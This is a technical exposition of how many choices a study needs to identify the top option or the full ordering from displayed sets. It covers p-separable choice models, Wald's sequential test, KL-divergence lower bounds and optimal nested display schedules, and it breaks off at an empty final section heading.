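# How many choices it takes to find people's top option, or their full ordering, from displayed sets and pairwise comparisons

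## Setting up the problem: orderings, displayed sets and noisy choices

Ranking from choices is the statistical problem of inferring which of several options a population prefers, using only what people pick from the sets they see. The simplest version, comparing two options at a time, goes back to the 1920s, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo each worked on it, Zermelo to rate chess players. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists wine tasting, university rankings, animal behaviour and the development of large language models among its later uses. People disagree with one another, so they can pick different options from the same set, and a single pick is weak evidence of what the population prefers. The number of picks a study needs depends on how noisy they are, which sets people see, and whether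 the goal is to find the top option or the full ordering.

*A Nearly Instance Optimal Algorithm for Top-k Ranking* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2017) uses the example of an online retailer choosing among handbag designs. Suppose the retailer has K designs. Visitors arrive one at a time, and each sees some of the designs and picks a favourite. The retailer records only that pick. A team that asks a succession of people to judge K candidate answers from a language model to one question faces the same problem. Both the retailer and the team can use the picks so far to choose what to show the next person, and both want to stop as soon as they safely can. *Robust Learning of Consumer Preferences* (Feng, Caldentey and Ryan, 2022) posed the problem in this form for a company testing products on consumers.

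### The plan of a study

The options that one person sees together form a *display set*, written S. A display set can contain any two or more options, so K options give 2^K − K − 1 possible display sets, or 1,013 for ten designs. The *choice probability* f(i|S) is the probability that a person who sees S picks option i. The team does not know these probabilities but assumes that each pick is an independent draw from them, which means that tastes do not drift during the study and visitors do not influence each other.

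*Learning to Select and Rank from Choice-Based Feedback* (Yang and Feng, 2024) divides a plan for the study into three parts. The *display rule* selects the next display set and may use every earlier set and pick. The *stopping rule* determines after each pick whether to continue. The total number of choices observed, τ, is random because it depends on the picks. The *recommendation rule* turns the record into an answer. An ordinary survey with a fixed questionnaire and a fixed number of respondents also fits this description, with a display rule that ignores the answers and a constant τ.

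The team also sets a *failure probability* δ, the largest probability it will accept of naming the wrong option or ordering. A plan meets this standard only if it is certain to end eventually and errs with probability at most δ under every set of choice probabilities that the team's assumptions allow. The *sample complexity* is the expected value of τ under one particular set of choice probabilities. The same plan can therefore finish quickly when visitors broadly agree and take a long time when they hardly agree.

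### One ordering behind the noise

With no restriction on the choice probabilities the task would be hopeless, since a design could win in one display set and lose in the next. Feng and colleagues assumed that the choices follow one unknown ordering of the options and that no two options tie. Yang and Feng give the formal version. Fix a number p between 0 and 1. Choice probabilities are *p-separable* if

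- in every display set S, each option in S has a positive probability and every other option has probability zero;
- the probabilities within each S sum to 1;
- a single strict ordering of all K options exists such that, for every display set S and any two options i and j in S with j ranked above i, f(i|S) ≤ p · f(j|S).

The main assumption is that the ordering is the same for every displayed set and that, in each set, people pick a lower-ranked option at most p times as often as any higher-ranked one. The number p is the *separation factor*. When p is near 0, people almost always pick the best option they see, and when it is near 1, their picks can be close to random.

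This assumption is stronger than it looks because the factor compounds. An option r places below the top of a display set gets at most p^r times the top option's share, so in a set of n options the top one must receive at least (1 − p)/(1 − p^n) of the picks, which is more than 1 − p however large the set. With p = 0.6, the favourite would take over 40% of the picks even from a hundred handbags, and the last of ten would get at most about 1% of the favourite's share. Few large sets of decent designs have so clear a favourite. A realistic p is often much closer to 1, because it must fit the most evenly split pair. If people split 51 to 49 over just one pair, p can be no lower than 0.96.

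Yang and Feng assume that the team knows p, but in practice it will not. The team can use a cautious upper bound instead and keep the guarantee, because choice probabilities that are p-separable are also separable with any larger factor. A larger factor does make the study longer. No bound below 1 will work if two options are exactly tied, or if the population prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Two models that agree on the full set and part ways on a pair

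The condition limits how close the options' choice probabilities can be but doesn't otherwise constrain them. In particular, it doesn't determine how the relative probabilities of choosing two options change when a third is added to the displayed set. The table shows two models that differ in this respect, for three options numbered from best to worst, with p = 0.6. Each cell gives the choice probabilities in the order of the options displayed.

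| Display set | Ordinal attraction model, p = 0.6 | Plackett-Luce model, weights 1, 0.6, 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.510, 0.306, 0.184 | 0.510, 0.306, 0.184 |
| {1, 2} | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| {2, 3} | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.625, 0.375 |
| {1, 3} | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.735, 0.265 |

In the *Plackett-Luce model*, also called multinomial logit, each option i has a positive weight w_i, and people pick it from a set S with probability f(i|S), which is w_i divided by the sum of the weights in S. For the full set the weights sum to 1.96, so people pick option 1 with probability 1/1.96 = 0.510. For the pair {1, 3} they sum to 1.36, and the probability rises to 0.735. Restricted to pairs, this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which i beats j with probability w_i/(w_i + w_j). Zermelo published it in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

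Going from pairs to larger sets relies on an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, it requires the choice probabilities in a smaller set to equal those in the larger set, rescaled to sum to 1, and this holds exactly when the probabilities come from Plackett-Luce weights. The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore doesn't depend on what else is displayed, a property known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, option 1 is 2.78 times as likely to be picked as option 3 whether or not option 2 is displayed. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use this property to estimate pairwise results from choices in larger sets. Among the picks that went to either i or j, the share that went to i estimates the probability that i would beat j head to head.

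The *ordinal attraction model* has no weights. Only an option's rank within the display set counts, and the probabilities fall by exactly the factor p from each rank to the next. For a set of n options, the one with local rank r has probability

f = p^(r−1) · (1 − p)/(1 − p^n).

If option 2 is removed from the full set, option 3 moves up to second place, and the odds of someone choosing option 1 over it fall from 2.78:1 to 1.67:1. In pairwise comparisons, every pair is equally hard to tell apart, including the best and worst options. The *error rate* e, the probability of choosing the worse option in a comparison, is p/(1 + p) for every pair, here 0.375. Feng and colleagues singled out this model because it is the hardest p-separable case for finding the top option.

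Both columns of the table are p-separable with p = 0.6. (Plackett-Luce choices are p-separable whenever each weight is at most p times the next larger one.) A team that only ever showed all three designs together could not learn which column applied, however many picks it collected; it would have to show {1, 3}.

The models also explain the noise differently. In the standard account of Plackett-Luce, described by Chen and colleagues, each person's valuation of an option is a common average plus a random disturbance from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, and the person picks the option with the highest total. For ordinal attraction, Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, found an account in which no individual makes mistakes. Each person has a private ranking and picks its highest member from any set. Rankings become rarer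 the further they are from a central one, where the distance adds a penalty each time an option sits directly above one that the central ranking places higher, with heavier penalties near the top of the list. With three options and p = 0.6, about 32% of people hold the central ranking 1-2-3, 19% hold 1-3-2, 19% hold 2-3-1, 11% each hold 2-1-3 and 3-1-2, and 7% hold 3-2-1. Adding up these people's choices from each set reproduces every number in the ordinal attraction column. About two thirds of this population do not hold the "true" ordering, so a team that reports it is describing the group as a whole rather than correcting individual errors.

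### Three goals

The most direct goal is to *name the top option*. Any other answer counts as a failure, even a runner-up that is almost as good.

A team may instead be content to *name a nearly best option*, within some tolerance ε, but definitions of the tolerance vary. Saha and Gopalan (2018) accept an option if it would beat the best one with probability above 1/2 − ε. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) sets the top weight to 1 and accepts any option whose weight is at least 1 − ε. Option 2 in the Plackett-Luce column has weight 0.6 and a 0.375 chance of beating option 1, so it meets the 2018 definition when ε exceeds 0.125 but meets the 2019 definition only when ε is at least 0.4.

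For this goal, the 2018 paper puts the number of choices needed in the worst case on the order of (K/ε²) log(1/δ), up to logarithmic factors when every display set must have the same size. This formula doesn't work for finding the exact top option, because it goes to infinity as ε goes to 0, so the 2019 paper replaces ε with the actual gaps in weight. Ruling out an option whose weight is Δ below the top takes at most on the order of 1/Δ² choices, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the top weight is 1, 1/Δ² is about 1 for an option with weight 0.01 and 10,000 for an option with weight 0.99. In a p-separable study, every gap below the top weight is at least 1 − p, so the number of choices needed to identify the top option exactly can have a finite upper bound.

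The third goal is to *recover the full ordering*. Any of ten options could be the best, but they can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and swapping ninth and tenth place is as much a failure as swapping first and second. Chen and colleagues study an intermediate goal, which is to find the set of the best few options without ranking them.

A retailer about to manufacture one bag probably needs only a nearly best design. When the two leading designs are very close, finding the exact winner can use most of the budget on a difference that hardly affects sales.

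### Two regimes

Papers also differ in what they hold fixed when deriving rates. Feng and colleagues, like Yang and Feng, fix the K options and their choice probabilities and let δ shrink towards zero. The number of choices needed then grows in proportion to log(1/δ), and they seek the exact constant of proportionality. Chen and colleagues instead hold the probability of success at a moderate level, 7/8 in their lower bound, and study how the number of choices needed grows with the number of options, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

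| Work | Choice model | Goal | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | p-separable | top option | constant on log(1/δ), K fixed |
| Yang and Feng | p-separable | top option; full ordering | the same, plus a remainder that does not depend on δ |
| Saha and Gopalan, 2018 | Plackett-Luce | nearly best option | worst-case order in K, ε and δ |
| Saha and Gopalan, 2019 | Plackett-Luce | top or nearly best option | order in terms of the gaps between weights |
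| Chen and colleagues | Plackett-Luce | set of the best few | order as K grows, success probability fixed |

Many apparent conflicts between papers come from comparing results across these rows. Saha and Gopalan found in 2018 that larger display sets do not improve the rate when people report only their favourite. Feng and colleagues recommend alternating at random between showing everything and showing just two options, which would be pointless if set size made no difference. Both can be right, because the 2018 result concerns orders of growth, which ignore constant factors. Reducing the number of people by a half or two thirds changes the constant on log(1/δ), which matters a good deal to a team paying its respondents. The papers also count choices differently. The 2018 paper uses the expected number, as Yang and Feng do, whereas the 2019 paper bounds the number that the study will exceed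 with probability at most δ.

A real study might have eight designs and δ = 0.05, which is at neither extreme. In *The Simulator*, Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) showed that the small-δ limit can be badly misleading at such values. In their example, a learner must find the highest of n noisy sources, knowing the list of average values but not which source has which. If all the others fall short of the best by the same gap Δ, the small-δ theory predicts that about log(1/δ)/Δ² measurements are needed. The true number is at least of the order of n/Δ², because the learner first has to find out which sources are worth measuring, and any of the n − 1 inferior sources might give high readings early on by chance. Ignoring constants, the log(1/δ) term is the larger one only when δ is below roughly e^(−n), which for twenty sources is a few in a billion.

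A team that knows p and faces ordinal attraction choices is in a similar position, since it knows all the probabilities and lacks only the labels. But the factor of n from the earlier result need not carry over in full, because the learner there measures one source at a time, while a single pick from a large display set gives a little information about every option in it.

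## Deriving the lower bound on the expected number of choices

The constant on log(1/δ) is easiest to find when the retailer has only two designs, A and B, and every visitor sees both. Suppose the separation factor is p = 0.6 and the choices are as noisy as that allows, so that 62.5% of visitors pick the better design and 37.5% pick the worse one. The retailer knows these percentages but not which design is better.

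### What one comparison is worth

A pick of A is 0.625/0.375 = 1.67 times as likely if A is the better design as it is if B is. A pick of B is equally strong evidence the other way. Statisticians take the logarithm of this likelihood ratio, because the evidence from independent picks then simply adds up. Each pick of A adds log(1.67) = 0.511 to the case for A, and each pick of B subtracts 0.511. If A really is better, the average gain per comparison is

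d = 0.625 × 0.511 − 0.375 × 0.511 = 0.1277.

This is an example of a *KL divergence*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who wrote about it in 1951. In general, let f be the true choice probabilities and f′ a rival set of choice probabilities that the team wants to rule out. For a display set S, the KL divergence is

D_S(f‖f′) = Σ f(i|S) log[f(i|S)/f′(i|S)],

where the sum runs over the options i in S. It is the average log-likelihood ratio per pick in favour of the truth over the rival. It is zero if f and f′ give the same probabilities in S, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For a single pair with error rate e, where the rival swaps the two options, it equals the *pairwise information* d = (1 − 2e) log((1 − e)/e).

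Each pick moves the total by 0.511, but the average gain is only 0.1277, so a handful of picks provides little evidence about which design is better. Over many picks, the accumulated gain outweighs the random variation. Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, explains that the KL divergence is important because it measures how fast the probability of a false hypothesis approaches zero as data accumulate. In the example, the odds that B is the better design shrink by about 12% per comparison in the long run.

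### Stopping at a lead of nine

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the sequential probability ratio test. The experimenter keeps observing until the log-likelihood ratio reaches a fixed level in either direction, and accepts the better-supported hypothesis. With two designs, every pick moves the ratio by the same amount, so the team only has to count picks. It stops as soon as one design leads the other by M picks, and names the leader. Yang and Feng point out that this is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a player wins or loses one dollar per round and leaves when M dollars up or down.

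If we swap the two designs throughout any sequence of picks that ends with the worse design M ahead, we get a sequence that ends with the better design M ahead. The swapped sequence has M more picks of the better design and M fewer of the worse one, so it is 1/p^M times as likely. The wrong ending is therefore p^M times as likely as the right one, and the test errs with probability p^M/(1 + p^M). For p = 0.6, a lead of eight gives an error probability of 1.65% and a lead of nine gives 0.998%, so a team that will accept δ = 0.01 needs M = 9.

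The average length of the study can be calculated from the better design's lead when the study stops. That lead is +9 with probability 0.990 and −9 with probability 0.010, which averages 8.82. Each comparison raises the lead by 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 on average. By Wald's identity, the expected total equals the expected number of steps times the average step, even when the number of steps depends on the outcomes, provided that the decision to stop never uses future picks. The expected number of comparisons is therefore 8.82/0.25 = 35.3. Individual studies vary widely around that average, and some end after nine picks in a row for the same design.

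No plan with the same guarantee can do noticeably better. For two designs, every plan that errs with probability at most δ, whichever design is better, needs on average at least

(1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ) / d

comparisons. At δ = 0.01 the numerator is 4.50 nats, the amount of evidence that a 1% error probability requires, and dividing by 0.1277 nats per comparison gives 35.3 again. If δ is set to the test's actual error probability, 0.998%, the test and the bound agree exactly.

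### The same argument for any study

The proof for two designs works almost unchanged for K options and any display rule. Its central inequality comes from *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014), which studies a learner who samples from several sources of random numbers, called arms, to find the one with the highest average. Feng and colleagues adapted the bound to choices by treating each display set as an arm whose outcome is the option a person picks instead of a number.

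Let option 1 be the true top option, and let f′ be any p-separable rival with a different top option. Suppose the team uses a plan that meets its failure probability δ. Let N(S) be the number of times the plan displays S before it stops, and let L be the log-likelihood ratio of the whole record, which is the sum of log[f(X|S)/f′(X|S)] over all displays S and the picks X made from them. The display rule adds nothing to L because, given the same past, it chooses each display with the same probability under f and f′, even if it is adaptive or randomized. Each pick changes L by a finite amount because p-separability gives every displayed option a positive probability of being picked.

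Wald's identity, applied to each display set separately and then summed, gives the average amount of evidence that the study collects:

E[L] = Σ_S E[N(S)] · D_S(f‖f′).

The other half of the proof shows how much evidence the guarantee requires. Consider the event that the plan names option 1. Under f this must happen with probability at least 1 − δ, and under f′, where option 1 is the wrong answer, with probability at most δ. Write P and P′ for its probabilities under f and f′. A record with log-likelihood ratio L is e^L times as likely under f as under f′, so P′ is the average under f of e^(−L), counting only the records in which the plan names option 1. This conversion from one set of probabilities to another is called a *change of measure*. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

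P′ ≥ P · exp(−E[L | the plan names option 1]).

Taking logarithms, L must average at least log(P/P′) over the records that end with option 1. The same reasoning applies to the records that end with another option, where L must average at least log((1 − P)/(1 − P′)). Weighting the two inequalities by P and 1 − P gives

E[L] ≥ P log(P/P′) + (1 − P) log((1 − P)/(1 − P′)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land heads with probabilities P and P′. It is smallest when the plan only just meets its guarantee, with P = 1 − δ and P′ = δ. It then equals (1 − 2δ) log((1 − δ)/δ), the numerator in the two-design bound. Kaufmann and colleagues replace this with log(1/(2.4δ)), which is slightly smaller but simpler.

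*Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) derives the same inequality in another way. Reducing data to a summary can never increase the KL divergence between two hypotheses, and the plan's final answer is a summary of the record, so the full record must contain at least as much evidence as the answer does. Wald's test with two designs always stops at a lead of exactly +9 or −9, so naming the leader preserves all the record's evidence about which design is better. The test can therefore meet the bound exactly.

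The proof depends on the guarantee under f′. A plan that always names option 1 without asking anyone would always be right under f, but the bound doesn't apply to it because it would always be wrong under f′.

### The closest rival and the best schedule

Combining the two halves gives one inequality for each rival: Σ_S E[N(S)] · D_S(f‖f′) ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)). The plan has to satisfy all of them at once. Let λ(S) be the share of all displays that go to S, or more precisely E[N(S)]/E[τ], so that the shares sum to 1. Dividing the inequality by E[τ] turns its left-hand side into an average rate of evidence per choice, and the rival with the lowest rate is the one that determines how long the study must last. A plan can do no better than to use the shares that make this lowest rate as high as possible. That highest value is the *information rate*,

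I*(f) = max over λ of min over f′ of Σ_S λ(S) · D_S(f‖f′),

where λ ranges over all ways of dividing displays among the display sets and f′ over all p-separable choice probabilities whose top option differs from that of f. (Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum.) The bound is then

E[τ] ≥ (log(1/δ) − log 2.4) / I*(f).

The minimum is over rivals because the team must rule out every one of them, and the most similar one takes longest. The bound therefore depends on the population as well as on p. With two designs and p = 0.6, a rival must give B at least 62.5% of the picks. If A's true share is 62.5%, the closest rival swaps the shares, and I* = d = 0.1277. If A's true share is 80%, the closest rival still gives B only 62.5%, and I* rises to 0.378, so the study needs about a third as many choices for the same δ.

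The order of the maximum and the minimum also matters, because the team has to choose one set of shares that works against all rivals, rather than a different set for each. Suppose there are three options and the team only ever shows {1, 2}. Some rival has option 3 on top but the same choice probabilities in {1, 2}, so D_S is zero for that set and the schedule's guaranteed rate is zero, however clearly people prefer option 1 to option 2. Any useful schedule therefore has to give some of its displays to sets that include option 3.

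*Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) introduced this way of combining all the rivals. The 2014 paper's bound for more than two arms uses rivals that alter one arm at a time and adds up the results, which generally gives a weaker bound. The combined version is also more natural in a choice study, because a rival that moves option 3 to the top must change the choice probabilities in every display set that contains option 3 and an option previously above it.

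The bound also applies to adaptive plans, which change their displays as they learn. The proof uses only the expected number of times the plan shows each set. These numbers always correspond to some set of shares λ, and the maximum already covers every possible λ. Adaptation is still useful because the best λ depends on f, including which option is on top, and the team learns about f only from the picks. If the team already knew the best shares, it could fix them in advance without losing anything in this bound. Garivier and Kaufmann's proof also implies that any plan that reaches the bound must use the optimal shares.

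### Where the idea comes from

The max-min formula goes back to Herman Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959), which studies a scientist who begins with tentative experiments, uses the results to design more informative ones, and stops when the evidence is sufficient. Chernoff assigned each experiment a cost c instead of fixing a failure probability, and let c shrink towards zero. According to the 1973 survey, the suggested procedure repeatedly estimates the true state of nature, then chooses the next experiment, possibly at random, to gather evidence as fast as possible against the closest alternative. It stops when the probability of being wrong is about the same size as c. The total expected cost is then close to c log(1/c)/I, where I is the same max-min of KL divergences, and any procedure that does better in one state of nature must do far worse in another.

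Chernoff's proof covered finitely many states of nature and finitely many experiments. Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, removed the first restriction. But optimality can fail with infinitely many states, and Chernoff gives the example of testing which of two drugs works better. If the drugs can be arbitrarily close in effect, the two hypotheses share a boundary where the information rate falls to zero, and the claim of optimality no longer holds. Later work dealt with this by separating the hypotheses with a range of differences so small that either answer is acceptable.

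In a choice study, using the separation factor p to keep the hypotheses apart means assuming that close calls never occur, which is a stronger assumption than that they don't matter. The value of p has a large effect on the bound. Suppose A's true share is 62.5%, but the team is cautious and assumes only that p is at most 0.9. A rival hypothesis then only has to put B's share at 52.6%, so the information rate drops from 0.1277 to 0.0461, and the bound at δ = 0.01 rises from 35 comparisons to 98.

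### The other Chernoff information

Textbooks use the name *Chernoff information* for a different quantity, which applies when the team commits to a sample size in advance. Suppose the retailer decides to collect n comparisons and name whichever design wins the majority. This goes wrong only if a population that favours the better design by 62.5 to 37.5 happens to produce a sample that is evenly split or worse. For large n, the probability of that shrinks roughly like e^(−Cn), where C is the Chernoff information. For one pair,

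C = −log(2√(e(1 − e))) = 0.0323 when e = 0.375.

It is also the KL divergence from an even split to the true shares. In general, Kaufmann and colleagues define it as the KL divergence from an intermediate distribution that is equally far from both hypotheses.

The exponent 0.0323 is about a quarter of d, so when δ is very small, a fixed sample must be about four times as large as the average sequential sample. Sequential sampling reduces the number of comparisons by less at the failure probabilities most teams would use. The table gives the numbers of comparisons for p = 0.6.

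| δ | Lower bound | Simplified bound, with log 2.4 | Wald's test, on average | Fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.8 | 11.2 | 17.1 | 25 |
| 5% | 20.8 | 16.6 | 21.9 | 43 |
| 1% | 35.3 | 29.2 | 35.3 | 85 |
| One in a million | 108.2 | 101.3 | 112.0 | 351 |

Fixing the number of comparisons in advance requires about twice as many at δ = 5% and about 2.4 times as many at 1%. Wald's test takes slightly more comparisons than the bound in three of the rows because the lead must be a whole number, which makes the test slightly more accurate than δ requires. A fixed sample is wasteful because sampling continues after the answer is clear, and stops on schedule even when the picks are nearly even.

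The choice between fixed and sequential sampling can also change which questions are best to ask. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) compares two ways to buy labels for a yes-or-no question. Crowd labels are right 75% of the time, while expert labels are blank 90% of the time and otherwise right 99.9% of the time. With exactly twenty labels, the error probability is 0.9% for the crowd and 6.1% for the experts, largely because all twenty expert labels may be blank. With twenty labels on average and freedom to stop at any time, it is 0.0017% for the crowd and 0.0005% for the experts. Chernoff information ranks the two pools as fixed sampling does (0.144 for the crowd and 0.098 for the experts), and KL divergence ranks them as sequential sampling does (0.55 and 0.69). A team that picks its display sets to maximise I* should therefore also plan to decide when to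 stop as the choices come in.

The fourfold reduction depends on knowing p. Without any bound on the separation factor, the closest alternative to a 62.5% share for A gives B barely more than half of the picks. The KL divergence is then 0.0316, slightly below the fixed-sample exponent of 0.0323, so sequential stopping has no advantage in this limit. Kaufmann and colleagues found the same pattern with two arms whose averages are unknown. For normally distributed outcomes with known variances, sequential and fixed-size studies have the same constant, and for yes-or-no outcomes the sequential constant is slightly worse. A team that doesn't know p still has a practical reason to stop sequentially, because it can't work out in advance how large a fixed sample it needs.

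### Where the bound is weak

The bound holds for every δ, but it can be far too low when δ is moderate. This is partly because of the simplification with log 2.4, which lowers the bound by about a fifth at δ = 5% and makes it useless once δ exceeds 0.42. The team can avoid this loss by using the exact numerator. A more serious problem is that the proof compares the truth with one rival at a time, so the numerator doesn't grow with the number of options. At δ = 0.5, even the exact numerator is zero. Yet with ten designs, a team that asks nobody will name the wrong design at least 90% of the time for some possible favourite, so it needs some data. The bound leaves out most of the choices needed to find out which options are serious contenders. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that these choices can make up most of a real study.

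Chernoff's own 1973 survey calls the approach "very coarse" for moderate sample sizes and reports simulations by Meeter, Pirie and Blot of two small problems. In one, the experimenter had to find the odd coin in a group. In the other, the experimenter knew the averages of three populations but not which average belonged to which population. With error probabilities of about 5%, Chernoff's procedure did worse than a method that chose experiments by how much they were expected to reduce uncertainty. This was apparently because Chernoff's procedure relies on its first few estimates as much as on later ones, so it can spend its early observations on uninformative experiments.

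The information rate is also very hard to compute. For ten designs, the maximum is over the shares of 1,013 display sets. The minimum is over every p-separable set of choice probabilities with a different top option. These cover 3,265,920 orderings and, for each ordering, a continuous range of values for thousands of probabilities. Yang and Feng describe the problem as very high-dimensional and non-convex, and consider it impractical to use I* directly. Computing I*(f) also requires knowing f, which the team is running the study to learn about. Feng and colleagues avoid both difficulties by planning for the population with the lowest information rate, the ordinal attraction model, for which the max-min problem can be solved.

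## Computing the bound and the best mix of display sets

Feng and colleagues found a closed form for the information rate of the ordinal attraction model, the hardest p-separable population. They also found that the best display sets for this model are nested: the top two options, the top three, and so on up to all K.

The rate of this hardest population is the one to use when the team knows only p and K. Other populations may need fewer choices, but no plan can guarantee a lower average for every population that p allows.

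### The evidence in one display

Number the options from best to worst and write [k] for the display set that contains the top k. Let *rival j* be the hypothesis that option j is really first and the others keep their order. Under rival j, option j takes the first-place share of the picks, and each of the j − 1 options that were above it slides down one place. In the ordinal attraction model, sliding down one place multiplies an option's probability by p. So, for any display set [k] that contains option j,

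- a pick of an option above j is 1/p times as likely under the truth as under rival j;
- a pick of option j itself is only p^(j−1) times as likely;
- a pick of an option below j is equally likely under both.

Measured in units of log(1/p), these picks score +1, −(j − 1) and 0 as evidence against rival j. Averaging over the true choice probabilities gives

average score = c_j/(1 − p^k), where c_j = 1 − j·p^(j−1) + (j − 1)·p^j.

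A display set without option j gives no evidence against rival j, because the remaining options keep their order and their probabilities.

With three handbag designs and p = 0.6, visitors who see all three pick them 51.0%, 30.6% and 18.4% of the time. The average score against rival 3 is 0.816 − 2 × 0.184 = 0.449, and multiplying it by log(1/0.6) = 0.511 gives 0.2294 nats of evidence per choice. The table lists the evidence from every display set.

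| Display set | Nats against "2 is first" | Nats against "3 is first" |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.1043 | 0.2294 |
| {1, 2} | 0.1277 | 0 |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0.1277 |
| {2, 3} | 0 | 0.1277 |

### Why no population is harder

The same scores work for populations that do not follow the ordinal attraction model. Let f be any p-separable population with the ordering 1 to K, and let f′ be any p-separable rival with option j first. Under f′, options 1 to j − 1 can together receive at most p + p² + … + p^(j−1) times option j's share. It follows from this limit that, under f′, the average of (1/p)^score is at most 1. Jensen's inequality then gives

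D_[k](f‖f′) ≥ log(1/p) × (average score under f).

So for every population and every rival, the average score is a lower bound on the evidence. The two are equal for the ordinal attraction model and rival j.

The remaining step is to find the population with the lowest floor. *Nested Elimination* (2023), the conference version of Yang and Feng's paper, includes a proof that the average score in [k] is lowest when the choice probabilities fall by exactly the factor p at each rank. The score drops when option j gets a larger share relative to the options above it, and when options further down take picks from the top of the list. The separation condition limits both effects, and the ordinal attraction model reaches both limits. A schedule of nested displays designed for that model therefore collects evidence at least as fast in every other p-separable population with the same ordering.

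### The best mix for three designs

If the retailer always shows all three designs, rival 2 sets the pace, at 0.1043 nats per choice. Showing only the top two gives more evidence against rival 2 but none against rival 3. Suppose the retailer shows all three a share x of the time and the top two otherwise. The rates are then

- 0.1043x + 0.1277(1 − x) against rival 2;
- 0.2294x against rival 3.

The first rate falls as x grows and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. They are equal when the retailer shows all three designs 50.5% of the time and the top two the other 49.5%. Both rates are then 0.1159, which is I*. Always showing all three would take 11% more choices for the same small δ.

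Including {1, 3} or {2, 3} cannot improve on this. Averaging the two columns of the table, with a weight of 90.7% on rival 2 and 9.3% on rival 3, gives 0.1159 for {1, 2, 3} and for {1, 2}, but only 0.0118 for the other two pairs. Any time spent on those two pairs therefore lowers a schedule's weighted average below 0.1159. Since no schedule can have a weighted average above 0.1159, none can keep both rates above it.

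The hardest case is close to a standard choice model. It differs from the Plackett-Luce population with weights 1, 0.6 and 0.36 only on {1, 3}. People in the Plackett-Luce population find {1, 3} easier, but not by enough to make it worth showing, so that population's information rate is also exactly 0.1159. A retailer that uses the best mix doesn't need to know which of the two models applies, and never learns it, because the mix leaves out {1, 3}.

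### The formula for any number of options

With K options, let λ_k be the share of displays that go to [k]. The rate of evidence against rival j is log(1/p) · c_j times the sum of λ_k/(1 − p^k) over k = j, …, K. The best schedule makes these rates equal for all K − 1 rivals. Let R be their common value in units of log(1/p). Only the full display contains option K, so its share must be

λ_K = R(1 − p^K)/c_K.

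Working down from there, each smaller set gets

λ_k = R(1 − p^k)(1/c_k − 1/c_(k+1)).

These shares are all positive because c_k increases with k. They must sum to 1, which determines R and gives the closed form:

log(1/p)/I* = 1/R = 1/(1 − p) + (1 − p) · Σ p^(k−1)/c_k, summed over k = 2, …, K.

The argument that rules out {1, 3} also works for larger K. The rivals can be weighted so that every nested set gives the same average evidence. These weights decrease with rank, while the evidence against an option depends only on its place within the display, so replacing one of the top n options in a display with a lower-ranked one always reduces the weighted average.

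Yang and Feng reach the same value by a different route. They analyse a plan that starts by showing everything and then drops options one at a time, and they derive a recursion for the time it spends at each stage, measured in multiples of log(1/δ)/log(1/p). With two options there is one stage, and for p = 0.6 its length is 1/(1 − 2 × 0.375) = 4. The closed form gives (1 + p)/(1 − p), which is also 4. With three options, the first stage depends on the share of the worst one:

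1/(1 − 3 × 0.1837) = 2.227.

The second stage starts with whatever lead option 2 has built up over option 3, and its length is

2 × (0.3061 − 0.1837) × 2.227/(1 − 2 × 0.375) = 2.182.

The total is 4.409, which matches the closed form, 2.5 + 0.4 × (0.6/0.16 + 0.36/0.352). The split also matches, since 2.227 is 50.5% of 4.409. Their plan uses each set for the right proportion of the time without computing the proportions.

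### Breadth and precision

Yang and Feng credit Feng and colleagues with pointing out a trade-off in choosing the display size. A large set lets people compare more options at once, while a small set makes each comparison clearer. The formulas quantify both advantages.

Suppose there are ten designs and p = 0.6. Showing only the top two gives 0.1277 nats per choice about which of them is better. Showing all ten gives 0.0822 nats, or 64% as much, because some visitors pick other designs. With p = 0.9, choices are noisier and spread more evenly over the ten, so the full display gives 29% as much evidence about the top two as the pair does.

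For lower-ranked options, the full display is better than even a direct comparison. With p = 0.6, one pick from all ten designs gives 0.490 nats against the hypothesis that the tenth is really first, while a pick from {1, 10} gives 0.1277. In the ordinal attraction model, visitors who see only the best and worst designs still pick the worst 37.5% of the time. Visitors who see all ten almost never pick it, and each pick of any other design counts against it. The same pick also counts against other low-ranked designs.

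The best schedule therefore uses large sets to rule out weak options and small sets to tell the strongest ones apart. The shares for ten designs are as follows.

| Display set | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 46.0% | 47.8% |
| Top 3 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| Top 4 | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| Top 5 to top 9, together | 9.2% | 15.7% |
| All 10 | 22.0% | 9.7% |

In both cases, nearly half of the visitors see only the top two options. As choices get noisier, the best mix includes the full set less often and sets of intermediate size more often. Always showing all ten would take 31% more choices than the best mix when p = 0.6, and two and a half times as many when p = 0.9.

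Feng and colleagues' rule of thumb, alternating between pairs and the full set, works well when people agree strongly. The best schedule of this kind takes about 6% more choices than the optimum at p = 0.6 but 39% more at p = 0.9, so the rule is only a rough guide when respondents are noisy.

The bound depends only on how often each set appears, so the team can choose the order. It can show all the options together first, when it knows least, and leave the close comparisons until it has found the leaders.

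### How the bound changes with K and p

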